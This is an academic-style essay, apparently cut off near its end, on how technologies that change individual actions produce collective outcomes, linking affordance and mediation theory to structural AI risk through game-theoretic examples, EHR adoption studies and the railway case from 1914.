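# How technologies that change individual action change whole populations: affordances, incentives and structural AI risk

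## Affordances, structural risk and the step between them

An affordance is an action that a technology makes possible, easier or harder for a particular actor in a particular setting. A doorway affords passage, and a telephone affords conversation with someone far away. Designers, sociologists and philosophers of technology borrowed the term from the psychology of perception to describe what artefacts do for their users. Structural risk, a newer idea from the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), is risk that arises without misuse or malfunction because a technology changes the situation and incentives that actors face. An example would be an arms race that nobody wanted.

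Affordances and structural risk apply at different scales. A doorway affords passage to one person at a time, whereas an arms race needs at least two states and usually involves more. Anyone who claims that a technology made the world more dangerous by making some act easier has to explain how separate actors, each doing what has become easier, end up in a situation that none of them chose.

### What an affordance is

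James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" and explained it in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception. The affordances of an environment, he wrote, are what it offers the animal, "either for good or ill". A surface that is nearly level, nearly flat, wide enough and rigid enough affords support, and if it is also knee-high it affords sitting. These properties matter only in relation to a body. Knee-high for a child is lower than knee-high for an adult, so a chair that affords sitting to a parent may afford only climbing to a toddler.

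Gibson also insisted that an affordance stays the same when the observer's wishes change. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts a person only when they have a letter to send. Gibson replied that the postbox affords letter-mailing all along, to "a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system". The box affords mailing only because sorters, carriers and other letter-writers in that community already behave in a settled way, and Gibson takes their behaviour as given.

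Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988 and changed its meaning. Norman (2008), in *Signifiers, Not Affordances*, explained that Gibson's affordances existed whether or not anyone could perceive them, while he had meant the perceivable ones. In his essay *Affordances and Design*, he took part of the blame for the confusion and wished he had written "perceived affordance", because a designer cares most about what the user believes is possible. Pan (2026), in *Affordances Theory*, a review of the field, illustrates the difference with a hidden door in a panelled wall. The door affords passage to everyone in the room, but nobody will walk through it until somebody knows where it is.

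The revised edition of Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) defines an affordance as a relationship between the properties of an object and the capabilities of the agent. Most chairs afford lifting to one adult, but a heavy chair affords it only to a strong person or to several people together. This relational reading is now the most common, though the field has no agreed theory. Koutamanis's *The Case for Design Affordances* (2025) lists half a dozen definitions and builds on the relational approach. Nunes's *The Affordances of Place* (2019) quotes the sociologist Ian Hutchby, for whom affordances "frame, while not determining" what people may do with an object.

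Affordances also come in degrees. Koutamanis, following earlier experimental work, describes them as a person's likelihood of performing an action successfully. His example is a path under low branches that one walker can take upright and another only by stooping or crawling. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) proposed a scale on which artefacts request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. An artefact's place on the scale for a given user depends on whether that user perceives the possibility, has the skill, and has cultural and institutional permission to act. Degrees matter for any argument about whole populations because a new technology often makes an existing act easier without making a new one possible, as photocopiers did for copying documents.

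Philosophers of technology work with a related idea, technological mediation, which is the way a technology in use shapes what people perceive, do and value. It is broader than affordance, since a device may change what its user notices or cares about as well as what they can do. FutureLearn's *Anticipating the Moral Dimensions of Technology-in-design*, a course text on the theory, distinguishes influences by their strength and by how openly they work. A coffee machine in a company's hall weakly and implicitly encourages employees to have more informal conversations. A tall building deliberately designed without a lift makes people take the stairs, which is also an implicit influence but a much stronger one. In both examples, the people affected are those who pass the machine or enter the building.

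### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe began with the two categories into which analysts of the time sorted the dangers of AI, misuse and accident. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, for example by making synthetic video for political disruption. Accident meant systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, the culprit or the faulty system, and so to remedies at that step, such as ethical guidelines, restricted access, punishment and more robust software. Because the chain is often much longer, they proposed that analysts also ask how a technology changes the environment in which people make decisions. For instance, it might make defensive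 preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, or make a competition look as if the winner takes everything.

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, AI and structure can each affect the other. Their main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after a first attack. If AI improved the collection and processing of data enough for a state to track its rival's submarines and missiles, the rival could no longer count on being able to strike back. Even a government with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. A war that began this way could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

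Structure may also change AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Structure's effect on AI is better documented than AI's effect on structure, though this case is one decision inside one company. The case also shows that structural risks and accidents overlap, since most people would call the crash an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. The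 narrower sense of structural risk, which excludes misuse and malfunction, needs an explanation of how individual acts produce collective harm, because there is no culprit or fault to point to.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. The comparison rests on a strong claim, that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically unchanged. The Whittlestone post explains that many hikers might set off the avalanche, so preventing it would mean stopping all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat the claim as the starting assumption of the structural perspective and do not test it. It is most convincing where there are many potential triggers, and is harder to defend for a crisis among five or six governments than for a slope with hundreds of hikers.

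Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as a historical example of such a crisis. According to a prominent interpretation, the European railway system contributed to the war's outbreak and scope. Armies had come to rely on interlocking train schedules, so governments had to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians and political scientists still debate how important the railways were, and they use the case only to illustrate a type of effect.

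### Payoffs, equilibria and externalities

This account relies heavily on the word "incentives", for which economists have more exact terms. Suppose sixty readers all arrive at nine at a library reading room with forty chairs, so each has a two-in-three chance of a seat. The library then starts opening at eight, and readers discover that they can come early, leave a coat on a chair and return later. Each of them values a seat more than three extra hours in bed.

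A payoff is what an actor gains or loses from an option, given what others do. A reader who alone comes early raises their chance of a seat from two in three to certainty, and that gain is worth more to them than the hour of sleep they lose. If all the others come early, a reader who sleeps in has no chance of a seat. So all sixty come at eight. This is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no actor gains by changing only its own. Forty people sit and twenty stand, as before, but everyone has lost an hour's sleep.

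Each coat on a chair also reduces the other readers' chances of finding a seat, but not its owner's. This is an externality, a harm or benefit that one person's choice brings to others but not to the person choosing. Externalities can be beneficial, as when one household's porch light makes the street easier to walk at night. The ones in the reading room are harmful, and they explain how choices that are sensible for each person can lead to an outcome that is worse for everybody.

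The example also shows two effects of restraint that the avalanche comparison does not distinguish. A reader who sleeps in is worse off, which is why the pattern holds. That reader's restraint also changes almost nothing for the room, because the other fifty-nine still fill the forty chairs. Equilibrium guarantees only the first effect. Whether one actor's restraint would change the outcome for the others depends on how many of them are ready to take its place.

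### Coleman's diagram

Sociologists have a standard picture of the traffic between individuals and populations. The American sociologist James Coleman drew it, and his colleagues call it Coleman's boat or Coleman's bathtub after its shape. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, traces it to a paper of 1986 and reports that it caught on after Hedström and Swedberg put a modified version into a 1998 anthology on social mechanisms. Its best-known home is the book by Coleman, *Foundations of Social Theory*, which takes up the relation between the micro and macro levels in its opening chapter. The diagram has four points:

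```
population conditions            population outcome
         |                                ^
         v                                |
individual situation  ------->   individual action
```

In the reading room, the new opening hours are the population condition. They put each reader in a new situation, each reader decides to come early, and the room is full of coats at eight. In *The Coleman Bathtub*, Foss (2008) calls the diagram one of the most useful expository devices in social science, but doubts whether all its arrows are causal and asks in particular whether a large entity such as an institution can cause a person to act. The downward arrow, from the hours to the reader's situation, is fairly harmless if it means only that opening hours determine which options a reader has and the reader chooses among them.

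The last arrow, from individual action up to the population outcome, is the hardest to explain. The others concern a single person, whom a psychologist or an economist can study in isolation. The last one combines the actions of many people, and knowing what each of them did is not enough to determine the result. Suppose a hundred voters rank three candidates. Forty put Adams first, thirty-five put Brown first, and twenty-five put Clark first and Brown second. If officials count only first choices, Adams wins by forty to thirty-five. If they eliminate Clark, who came last, and count those voters' second choices instead, Brown wins by sixty to forty with the same ballots.

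Coleman made a similar point with a game. As *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012) recounts, he described a simulation game as a set of roles that give the players their interests, rules about what each may do and in what order, and rules for how each player's actions affect the others. Someone who knew every move but not this last set of rules could not work out how the game ended. Aggregation, the process by which many individual actions produce an outcome for a whole population, depends on rules of this sort, and outside games and elections most of them are unwritten.

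Another difficulty is that the diagram runs only once, from left to right. Readers who find the room full of coats on Monday will behave differently on Tuesday, so one day's outcome affects the next day's conditions. A full account has to follow this loop until behavior settles, if it ever does.

### Five links from affordance to population

It helps to break the route into five links and ask which of them any claim about a technology supports. As a test, the railway story would have to run as follows.

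1. An act becomes easier. Railways allowed a general staff to bring a whole army to the frontier fast. The interlocking schedules also made some acts harder, such as mobilising in part or pausing halfway.
2. Actors do it more. Staffs built their war plans around rapid, complete mobilisation by rail.
3. Others' payoffs change. A government that waited while its neighbour mobilised now stood to lose much more than it would have when armies marched.
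4. They respond until behaviour settles. Each government prepared to mobilise as soon as it believed that another was about to, and none could gain by planning for delay on its own.
5. The new pattern lasts or spreads. The schedules outlived the circumstances in which officers drew them up, and in the crisis of 1914 governments had no slower plan ready.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe go from the schedules to the war in a few lines. Their account depends on the steps in between, and each step is a historical claim that could be false.

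An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect of the third link can be. Two states both prefer peace. If both hold back, each gets 4. A state that mobilises against one that holds back gets 3, and if both mobilise, each gets 1. Before the railways, a state that holds back while the other mobilises gets 0, because it has time to catch up. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. Its expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from mobilising, so holding back is better if *p* is above one half. Now suppose that with railways, a state that holds back while the other mobilises no longer has time to catch up and gets −6. The expected payoff from holding back falls to 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), and holding back is better only if *p* is above seven eighths. Neither government has become more aggressive, and mutual restraint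 is still an equilibrium. But it is now fragile, because a modest doubt about the other side that would have made no difference before is enough to make both states mobilise.

The avalanche comparison has a weakness, visible in the same numbers. With two players, one government's conduct matters a great deal before the crisis peaks, because anything it does to raise the other's estimate of *p* may keep both at home. The claim that a single agent's change leaves the risk untouched is true only once the other side has decided to move.

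The historians' dispute also matters for the links. The interpretation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe report treats the war as largely the result of defensive decisions and uncertainty, and the arithmetic above is based on the same assumption. If one of the governments wanted a war, its payoffs already favoured mobilising and the railways were a tool it used, so the case would look much more like misuse. Whether 1914 is an example of structural risk therefore depends on what the governments wanted, which no study of the railways alone can settle.

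Affordance theory is most useful for the first two links. The first is its subject by definition. Gibson's version helps less with the second, because he separated the affordance from the observer's needs, and a possibility that is always there cannot explain why people take it up more often. Norman's attention to what users perceive fills part of this gap. So do Davis and Chouinard's conditions of skill and legitimacy, which help to explain why one group takes up a possibility that another ignores. According to Pan's review, the theory's unit of analysis is the individual, although some researchers now ascribe affordances to teams and whole organisations.

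Work on affordances contains hints of the third link. Gibson wrote that "behavior affords behavior", and he held that buyers and sellers offer each other possibilities that neither has alone. Koutamanis observes that a chair with someone in it generally no longer affords sitting to others. One person's act has changed what another can do, which is the beginning of an externality. Affordance theorists do not go on to ask what the person left standing will do next, or whether many such people will settle into a stable pattern. Gibson considers one buyer and one seller, and leaves aside the price that a market of them would reach.

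## How affordance research treats groups and organisations

For more than a decade, affordance researchers who study information technology at work have tried to explain how hundreds of employees using one system change their organisation. Their studies are the best evidence that affordance theory extends beyond the individual. In nearly all of them, however, the employer wants a particular result and can train, equip and instruct its staff.

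### A health record at twenty-five clinics

The fullest account, *A Theory of Organization-EHR Affordance Actualization* (Strong, Volkoff and colleagues, 2014), describes how a medical group in the north-eastern United States introduced an electronic health record (EHR). The group had about 250 physicians, 1,500 other employees and 25 clinic sites, which ran semi-independently under a strong central administration. The researchers observed the phase when the group put computers in examination rooms and physicians had to start entering notes and ordering tests themselves.

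The researchers conducted 110 interviews with staff, shortly before the launch, about six weeks after it and again after a year. The first two rounds covered six physicians at six sites, each with a practice manager, a nurse, a medical assistant and a member of the support staff. For the third round, they added four sites where people had begun to use the record in unexpected ways. The clinic helped choose the physicians, and the sample included doubters as well as supporters. Interviews on this scale can show how a change happened, but they give little evidence of how common each reaction was among the 250 physicians.

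Strong and colleagues had not set out to study affordances. They adopted the idea because staff talked less about the software's features than about what it let them do or stopped them doing. From these answers the researchers drew eight affordances of the record:

- capturing and archiving patient data
- using that data at any time and from anywhere
- coordinating care across sites
- standardising data, processes and roles
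- monitoring operations
- substituting one professional for another
- bringing richer information into clinical decisions
- shifting work between roles

They found that the existing literature on affordances lacked a theory of how people turn a possibility into an act, of affordances in organisations, and of several affordances that depend on one another. Psychologists who write about stairs, for instance, assume that anyone who can climb them will do so easily when they want to go up. The physicians still had to learn how to do what the technology made possible.

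Strong and colleagues therefore separate an affordance from its actualisation, the actions people take to make use of it. Each action aims at what they call an immediate concrete outcome, such as a digital note, which is a step towards a distant goal such as better care. This distinction helps explain the second of the five links, from an easier act to more of it. Two physicians had the same system and the same employer. One had always loathed dictating notes and was delighted to type. The other was still dictating after a year, because patients came with back pain, a rash and migraines all at once, and the software's templates (ready-made forms for common conditions) handled one complaint at a time.

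At the level of the clinic, the theory uses an idea from research on collective properties, that different structures can serve the same function. A person's memory depends on neurons and an organisation's on files and routines, but both store what has been learned. Similarly, both a physician and a medical group can standardise. Organisations can therefore be said to have affordances, but this doesn't explain how one level produces the other. Some nurses wrote templates for routine telephone advice, each tailored to one physician's preferences. Each physician's patients then received uniform advice, but the advice still differed between physicians, so a lot of standardising by individuals had produced little standardisation across the clinic.

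The third gap led to a diagram in which arrows show how affordances depend on one another. Some dependence is strict, since nobody can look up data that nobody has entered. Other dependence is looser. For example, managers can replace an absent nurse even if physicians send requests to a nurse by name, but there are fewer delays if the requests go to a pool of nurses. The timing of use reflected this order. Most physicians and nurses used the first two affordances routinely within two months, while some took up to a year to start monitoring the delivery of care through the record.

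These arrows come close to the third link, in which one person's action changes the position of others. A physician at one site can read only what a colleague at another has recorded. But the arrows connect affordances, and don't show who has to enter the information, who benefits from reading it, or whether the person entering it has any reason to do so.

### From one physician's notes to a shared archive

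The affordance of capturing and archiving data is the easiest to trace from start to finish. After an examination, a physician types or dictates a note, and a nurse records a vaccination. The software stores both in a common database, which the group had already loaded with at least two years of each patient's history. On a Saturday, a different physician at another site opens the record and finds everything there. After a year, one physician had no doubt that care had improved, although this is interview testimony rather than a measurement of patients' health.

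Strong and colleagues use three measures to judge how well individual actions combine. *Consistency* is whether the actions are compatible. Typing, dictating into voice-to-text software and speaking to a scribe are compatible because they all put the note into the database. *Extent* is how fully people take up an action. Many physicians typed some notes but few gave up dictation entirely, so the group went on paying for a costly transcription service until it bought the voice-to-text software. *Alignment* is whether the actions serve the organisation's long-term goals. Some physicians sent requests to a nurse they trusted, to protect the quality of their own patients' care, but managers wanted the requests in a shared pool so that any nurse could take them.

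This account of aggregation is better than critics of affordance theory usually allow, but its measures help a manager notice a shortfall without predicting its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient sees five clinicians in a year and that each enters a full note 80% of the time. If their lapses are independent, the year's record is complete for only about a third of such patients (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each clinician improves modestly, to 95%, the share more than doubles, to 77%. Strong and colleagues warn that even one person who falls short on a basic affordance can hold up the whole organisation, but they offer no rule for calculating a clinic-wide result from a given level of individual use.

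In the medical group, the database and management supplied what the theory leaves out. The database pooled whatever staff entered. Management's part began with training. Staff attended classes for their role in the week before the launch, and trainers stayed on site for one or two weeks afterwards, while physicians saw half their usual number of patients. When physicians found themselves working an hour or more longer each day, managers convened a task force, moved clerical work to other staff, tried out scribes and finally paid for the dictation software. Strong and colleagues think this prompt attention may explain why the project succeeded, when physicians elsewhere had resisted similar systems.

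The interviews also describe externalities, where one person's convenience creates a problem for someone else, though the researchers do not use the word. A physician who builds a note from several templates saves typing, but a colleague who reads it later may be unable to tell which phrases matter and which came with the template. A nurse who sends a message no longer has to track the physician down, but a physician busy with patients may not see an urgent message for 45 minutes. Practice managers worked with their staff on the messaging problem, adapting to when each physician checked messages. People who share an employer can take such a complaint to someone with the authority to act on it.

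### What the physicians stood to gain

Several of the same researchers later modelled the difference between what the organisation gained and what its physicians gained, which the interviews had left vague. *Dynamics of EHR Implementations*, by Langarudi, Strong and colleagues, describes a simulation built on the clinic data. Physicians in the simulation are paid per visit and lose time to data entry, while the organisation saves on paper records, repeated tests and malpractice premiums. Each physician divides 134 waking hours a week among patients, the electronic record and leisure.

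In the model, the launch goes well at first. Then the hours that physicians spend on the record lengthen waiting times, and physicians shorten their visits to cope. Patients become dissatisfied and leave, which cuts physicians' income, and some physicians leave too. Managers lose commitment and the staff return to their old routines. The index of physicians' use of digital data in their practice, which runs from 0 to 1, never rises above about 0.06. Langarudi and colleagues ran the model a thousand times with different policy settings and found no combination that prevented the failure.

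A change in pay did prevent it. They tried one scheme that kept payment by the visit but raised it when physicians' satisfaction fell, and two that replaced it with a salary. All three led physicians to use the record much more. But patients waited longer than in the failed launch, and under two of the schemes they ended up less satisfied.

Langarudi and colleagues had no historical data against which to test the model, and its rules for how physicians react are their own assumptions. The model is also hard to reconcile with what happened at the clinic, where staff were still using the record after a year although the 2014 study mentions no change in physicians' pay. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about this clinic. As theory, it goes further than the original because it starts from what people gain and lose and calculates a result for the whole organisation. This method came from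 an earlier model of why quality programmes fail in companies, not from affordance theory. The model also works with averages, so no physician in it reacts to what another physician does. Only an employer, or somebody else who pays the physicians, could apply its remedy.

### Users, organisations and societies

*Organizational Affordances* (Vyas, Chisalita and Dix, 2016) instead distinguishes affordances for a single user, for an organisation or work group, and for a society. A unicycle affords movement only to someone with the skill to ride it. A mobile phone affords communication to a group only if everyone in it has one. Stones afford building pyramids only to a society with a certain level of sophistication and kind of politics. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the levels have no sharp boundaries, and they separate organisation from society mainly by how far an effect spreads and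 how long it lasts.

Vyas and colleagues connect the levels using structuration theory, the sociologist Anthony Giddens's account of how people's actions create and reproduce the social structures that in turn enable and limit what people do. They argue that four conditions shape this loop in the workplace: the technology, the culture, the distribution of power, and what people know and believe about the system. The loop adds to Coleman's diagram, which runs only once, but structuration theory is too general to predict where the loop will settle. They use the phone example to illustrate a level, and don't ask how many people need to own a phone before the rest find it worth buying one.

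Their two case studies are more of a challenge to the idea that managers add up individual actions, because in both, staff used a system in ways that management did not want. In the Dutch tax office, the budget software did not let staff undo an error, only offset it with an equal amount, so every mistake stayed on record. Managers wanted accuracy and offered a trophy to whoever made the fewest errors. The junior employees who entered the figures, in a department that prided itself on not making mistakes, came to regard the software as a "history pool of employee mistakes". They tended to avoid it and made many errors.

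In the other case, a multinational bank told its staff to spend less time serving customers and more time selling. It dismissed a quarter of its employees and began to replace its software with applications that fitted the new rules. Some branch managers left the old software running, and employees who still believed in helping customers used the old software to provide services that the bank no longer permitted.

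So an organisation can develop a pattern that its leaders oppose, which means coordination from the top cannot be the whole explanation. But management still created the situation people were reacting to. Junior staff at the tax office behaved alike largely because the same superiors put them all under the same pressure. The trophy also made each employee's chance of winning depend on how many errors the others made. This is a payoff in the strict sense, and it might have given employees a reason to enter as few figures as possible. Vyas and colleagues discuss the trophy as an instrument of power, not as a contest. At the bank, the forbidden services depended on branch managers who tolerated them and on applications that the bank was shutting down one by one.

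Vyas and colleagues also define affordance as use itself, unlike Strong and colleagues. Under this definition, an affordance cannot explain why use increased, and the first two links merge into one.

### Individualised, collective and shared affordances

A group may fail to make a change even when all its members want it. In *Why Do People Reject New Technologies and Stymie Organizational Changes*, the organisational researcher Paul Leonardi (2009) describes how engineers at a major car manufacturer rejected a new simulation tool and so stalled a reorganisation they favoured. He traces their view of the tool to conversations with managers, colleagues and customers and to their own use of its features. In his account, the change failed because what they heard about the tool did not match what they experienced when using it.

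Leonardi later distinguished three ways a group can take up a technology, summarised in Eshraghian, Hafezieh and Harwood's *Information artefacts in practice* (2015). An affordance is individualised when one person uses the technology differently from the rest of the group, shared when all the members use it in the same way, and collective when members together accomplish something that might otherwise be impossible. Collective affordances are more likely where work is highly specialised and people use different features, as when one colleague prepares data that another analyses.

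The evidence for shared affordances came from two groups of engineers who used simulation software in car design. For more than three months, neither group's advice network (who asked whom for help) changed, while the engineers used different features and could not compare their results. Then one group converged on a common set of features, which let its members compare results, and its advice network changed. The other group did not converge, and its network showed no such change.

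This is a real rule of aggregation, because the result depends on how alike the engineers' uses are. If they all use the software heavily but differently, they get no benefit from it as a group. The rule does not explain why the engineers converge on the same features. Comparable outputs are useful to an engineer only if colleagues have chosen the same features, so several feature sets could each be an equilibrium, and so could everyone choosing differently. Since all of them would benefit from agreement, a conversation or an instruction from a manager might be enough to move them from one equilibrium to another.

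Eshraghian and colleagues' own study, based on 25 interviews in and around six Iranian organisations, involves less coordination. These organisations used Western business software without support from its makers and relied on local developers to adapt it. The adapted applications often crashed, especially when the original maker released an update. At a vegetable-oil producer, new patches for Microsoft Windows could disrupt locally built programs, and staff learned to expect trouble. This is an externality between organisations, because one company's decision caused problems for others with which it had no relationship. The study focuses on how the interruptions affected employees' awareness of their own roles, rather than on this externality.

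### Whole fields, and actors that compete

Klecun, Hibberd and Lichtner (2016), in *Affordance theory perspectives on IT and healthcare organization*, propose studying affordances across an organisational field (a set of organisations active in the same area, such as healthcare). They argue that some consequences of a technology may arise from things that cross organisational boundaries, so researchers should look at whole technological architectures as well as single systems. They also propose mapping where affordances complement each other and where gaps help or hinder organisations "in achieving a shared goal".

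The phrase is reasonable for a surgery, a laboratory and a hospital that treat the same patient, but it is less safe as a general assumption because interests can differ even within one hospital. Petrakaki, Klecun and Cornford studied the introduction of a national electronic patient record in an English hospital and found that it made possible some standardisation of professionals' conduct, less autonomy for them and larger roles for nurses. A nurse and a consultant could reasonably disagree about whether these changes were an improvement.

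The difficulty is greater between organisations. Suppose two independent clinics compete for the same patients and each could open its records to the other. Reading the rival's records is worth 5 to a clinic, because it avoids repeating tests. Opening its own records reduces its payoff by 2, because its patients can then leave without losing their history. Each clinic would gain 3 if both opened their records. But whatever the rival does, a clinic is better off by 2 if it keeps its own closed, so both keep them closed and get 0. This problem did not arise between sites of the medical group, because one administration had bought a single database for all of them.

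Some of the method still works here. The distinction between an affordance and its actualisation fits the clinics, since both could share records and neither does. The diagram of dependence still applies, because nobody can read a closed record, and an analyst could measure the extent of sharing. Alignment does not apply, because the clinics have no common goal against which to judge their actions. For Strong and colleagues, an affordance belongs to an organisation to the extent that the resulting outcomes support the organisation's goals. An arms race that every participant would rather avoid supports nobody's goals, so their scheme can include it only as a side effect.

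Competition is a harder problem here than the lack of a manager. Engineers who all want comparable results can settle on the same features by talking to each other. The two clinics could promise each other to open their records, but each would still do better by keeping its own closed. A regulator could change that by fining a clinic more than 2 for closed records, as could a binding contract with the same penalty. Either would bring back the kind of authority that the medical group had from the start. To work out what happens without that authority, an analyst has to know what each clinic gains or loses given the other's choice, which a list of affordances does not include.

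## Whether mediation theory can explain collective effects

Clinics that keep their records closed are responding to each other as much as to their software. Mediation theory began with the simpler case of one person using one device to deal with the world. For more than a decade, critics have complained that it leaves out groups, markets and politics, and its defenders have tried to add them. Each addition can be judged by whether it helps predict which collective pattern will follow when many people adopt a technology.

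### One user and one device

Mediation theory belongs to postphenomenology, a school founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde. Postphenomenology grew out of phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it. Ihde kept this starting point but gave up the search for timeless essences and studied particular devices in use. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), he distinguished four relations between people, technology and the world. In the usual notation, an arrow points from whoever perceives or acts to what they perceive or act on, and brackets group things that work as one.

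- **Embodiment:** (human – technology) → world. The wearer looks through a pair of glasses and forgets them.
- **Hermeneutic:** human → (technology – world). A doctor reads an X-ray image to learn the state of a lung.
- **Alterity:** human → technology (– world). A caller argues with an automated service line as if with another person.
- **Background:** human (– technology – world). The heating keeps a room warm while nobody thinks about it.

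Every scheme of human-technology relations in mediation theory contains one human. *System-Phenomenology* (Dameski, Spahn and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this. First, Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology by analysing how things appear in one person's stream of consciousness, and most later phenomenologists who wrote about other people started from a meeting between one self and another. Second, many other theories also take the individual as their basic unit, which keeps the analysis manageable. The approach works well for a single scene. For example, Peter-Paul Verbeek, the Dutch philosopher who built mediation theory on Ihde's relations, applied it to the ultrasound scan, which gives expectant parents a new decision to make.

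Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, points out that Ihde's 1990 book also proposed a "cultural hermeneutics" and a study of the contemporary lifeworld as a whole. Ihde's followers, and Ihde himself in later years, concentrated on individuals and their devices, partly because they wanted philosophy to stay close to practice. Ritter thinks that studying people only while they use a technology misses some of its effects. Aeroplanes, for example, make the world appear as a place one could cross, even to people who are not flying. He also asks how philosophers can generalise from such cases. A careful description of one commuter with a phone does not show which details would recur among a million commuters.

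### What the critics say is missing

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the Marxist tradition of critical theory, warned that postphenomenology risks "methodological individualism", the explanation of social facts entirely through individuals (quoted in D'Agostino, 2025, *Technology, Labor, and Living Body*). Dameski and colleagues report that he suggested changing "human" to "humans" in the schemes. They also cite Arzroomchilar's 2022 proposal to add elements of the social construction of technology, a research programme on how rival groups contest a device's design before one version prevails.

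Extending mediation theory from one person to a group is harder than it looks. In online group polarisation, for example, people who talk mainly to those who agree with them end up with more extreme views than they started with. A mediation theorist can describe what a feed does to one reader, such as making some opinions seem common and others marginal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four people hold views of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Each moves to the average view in their feed and then one point further in the same direction, because most of the arguments they read were on that side. If every feed shows all four views, the average is 0, there is no side to lean towards, and everyone ends at 0. If each feed shows only the reader's own side, the averages are −2 and 2, and the two pairs end at −3 and 3. The gap between the two sides' averages grows from 4 to 6.

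All four readers respond to the screen by the same rule in both cases. Whether they come to agree or split into two camps depends on who appears in whose feed, so a study of how the screen affects a reader would not show which will happen. Whether real platforms divide people like this is a separate empirical question.

The telescope raises the same difficulty. Ritter uses Ihde's analysis of it to argue that a technology can change the whole framework of experience, since people began to experience the world differently after its introduction and still do. Yet few of Galileo's contemporaries looked through one. The embodiment relation describes Galileo looking through the telescope, but most other people's picture of the heavens changed through books, courts and universities, and at each step somebody could have refused to pass the news on.

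Other critics object that the school neglects politics and economics. Rosenberger, who works within the school, names Rao, Jongerden, Lemmens and Ruivenkamp among its best critics in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (2024). In 2015 they confronted it with Marxist accounts of power. D'Agostino takes a similar line. He counts 61 uses of the word "people" in Verbeek's 2020 chapter *Politicizing Postphenomenology* and objects that no such undifferentiated group exists. Machinery that is good for the factory owner is bad for the worker, and a satellite that helps a travel blogger find the way also guides the drone that kills a civilian. He thinks Feenberg's plural does not go deep enough either. In his view, a designer's aim of keeping users on a platform for as long as possible explains very little about how those users treat one another, which depends on how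 their society organises work.

Unlike Ihde's schemes, this objection accounts for the different payoffs that an owner and a worker get from the same machine. D'Agostino also holds that societies selectively adopt the technologies that sustain the prevailing economic order most efficiently, help it through crises and fit most easily into people's bodies and habits. This rule is too loose to use for prediction, because two competing clinics that keep their records closed are working within the same economic order as two that open theirs when a regulator imposes fines.

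### Verbeek's replies

Verbeek accepted part of the criticism. According to Dameski and colleagues, the 2020 chapter distinguishes micro-processes, in which technologies shape what individuals perceive and do, from macro-processes, in which social practices and shared frameworks of interpretation form. D'Agostino describes three ways the chapter connects them. First, the design of technologies imposes norms on social life, and Verbeek wants citizens to take democratic responsibility for these norms. Second, technologies influence which issues become public concerns, because people learn about much of the world through them. Third, political life needs material spaces, a point Verbeek thinks Hannah Arendt almost overlooked in her theory of political action. City squares and social media affect who meets whom and what they can do together.

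The point about space is the most promising for a theory of collectives, because people share spaces. A square with room for ten thousand people makes possible a different gathering than a chat group limited to two hundred. But the same square can stay empty for years if each person stays home because they expect the others to, so its design does not determine whether people will gather there.

Verbeek (2015) argued in *The Struggle for Technology* that macro-level analysis risks losing touch with its subject if it has no micro-level analysis beneath it. He was replying to the philosopher Pieter Lemmens, who had argued from neo-Marxist sources that digital technologies create a new proletariat and weaken society's ability to act together. Verbeek objected that Lemmens was applying frameworks that predated information technology, without examining actual devices. As counterevidence he mentioned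 the "Facebook revolutions" in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia, where he thought information technology had opened new political spaces, though he saw good reasons not to overestimate social media's role.

Verbeek is right to ask for evidence about individual users. If digital devices do not distract the people who use them, a theory of a distracted society has no basis. Such evidence can test a claim about a collective, but it does not supply one. Many other countries had Facebook users during the Egyptian uprising, and most had no uprising of their own. The idea that Facebook opens political spaces fits those countries as well as it fits Egypt, because people can leave a space unused. Lemmens's position has the opposite weakness. If digital technologies weaken collective action in general, the Egyptian protests are hard to explain.

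Dameski and colleagues agree that the macro level needs a place in the theory, but they find it short on concrete detail. Their example is smoking at Dutch railway stations, which was first unrestricted, then limited to marked spots, and finally banned. They attribute the change to rival lobbies and a National Prevention Agreement. The case involves a collective, but describing how smokers relate to their cigarettes would not have helped anyone foresee the ban.

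### Benches and frogs

Rosenberger claims less for postphenomenology, conceding that it is not a political, ethical or social theory and contains no account of democracy, rights or capitalism. He still thinks it can serve political criticism, especially through Ihde's idea of multistability, which holds that a device can have several stable uses, but not just any use. A pen is for writing, for example, but film characters also stab each other with pens. Rosenberger calls the prevailing use the "dominant stability" and asks for whom it is dominant and over whom.

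Rosenberger's main case is the design of public space against homeless people. People can sleep on a bench as well as sit on it until a city fits armrests between the seats. Some cities also alter litter bins so that nobody can take food or recyclables out of them, or clear parks and underpasses with sprinklers and loud noise. He sees these measures as a small part of a larger agenda, backed by laws, to push unhoused people out of shared spaces.

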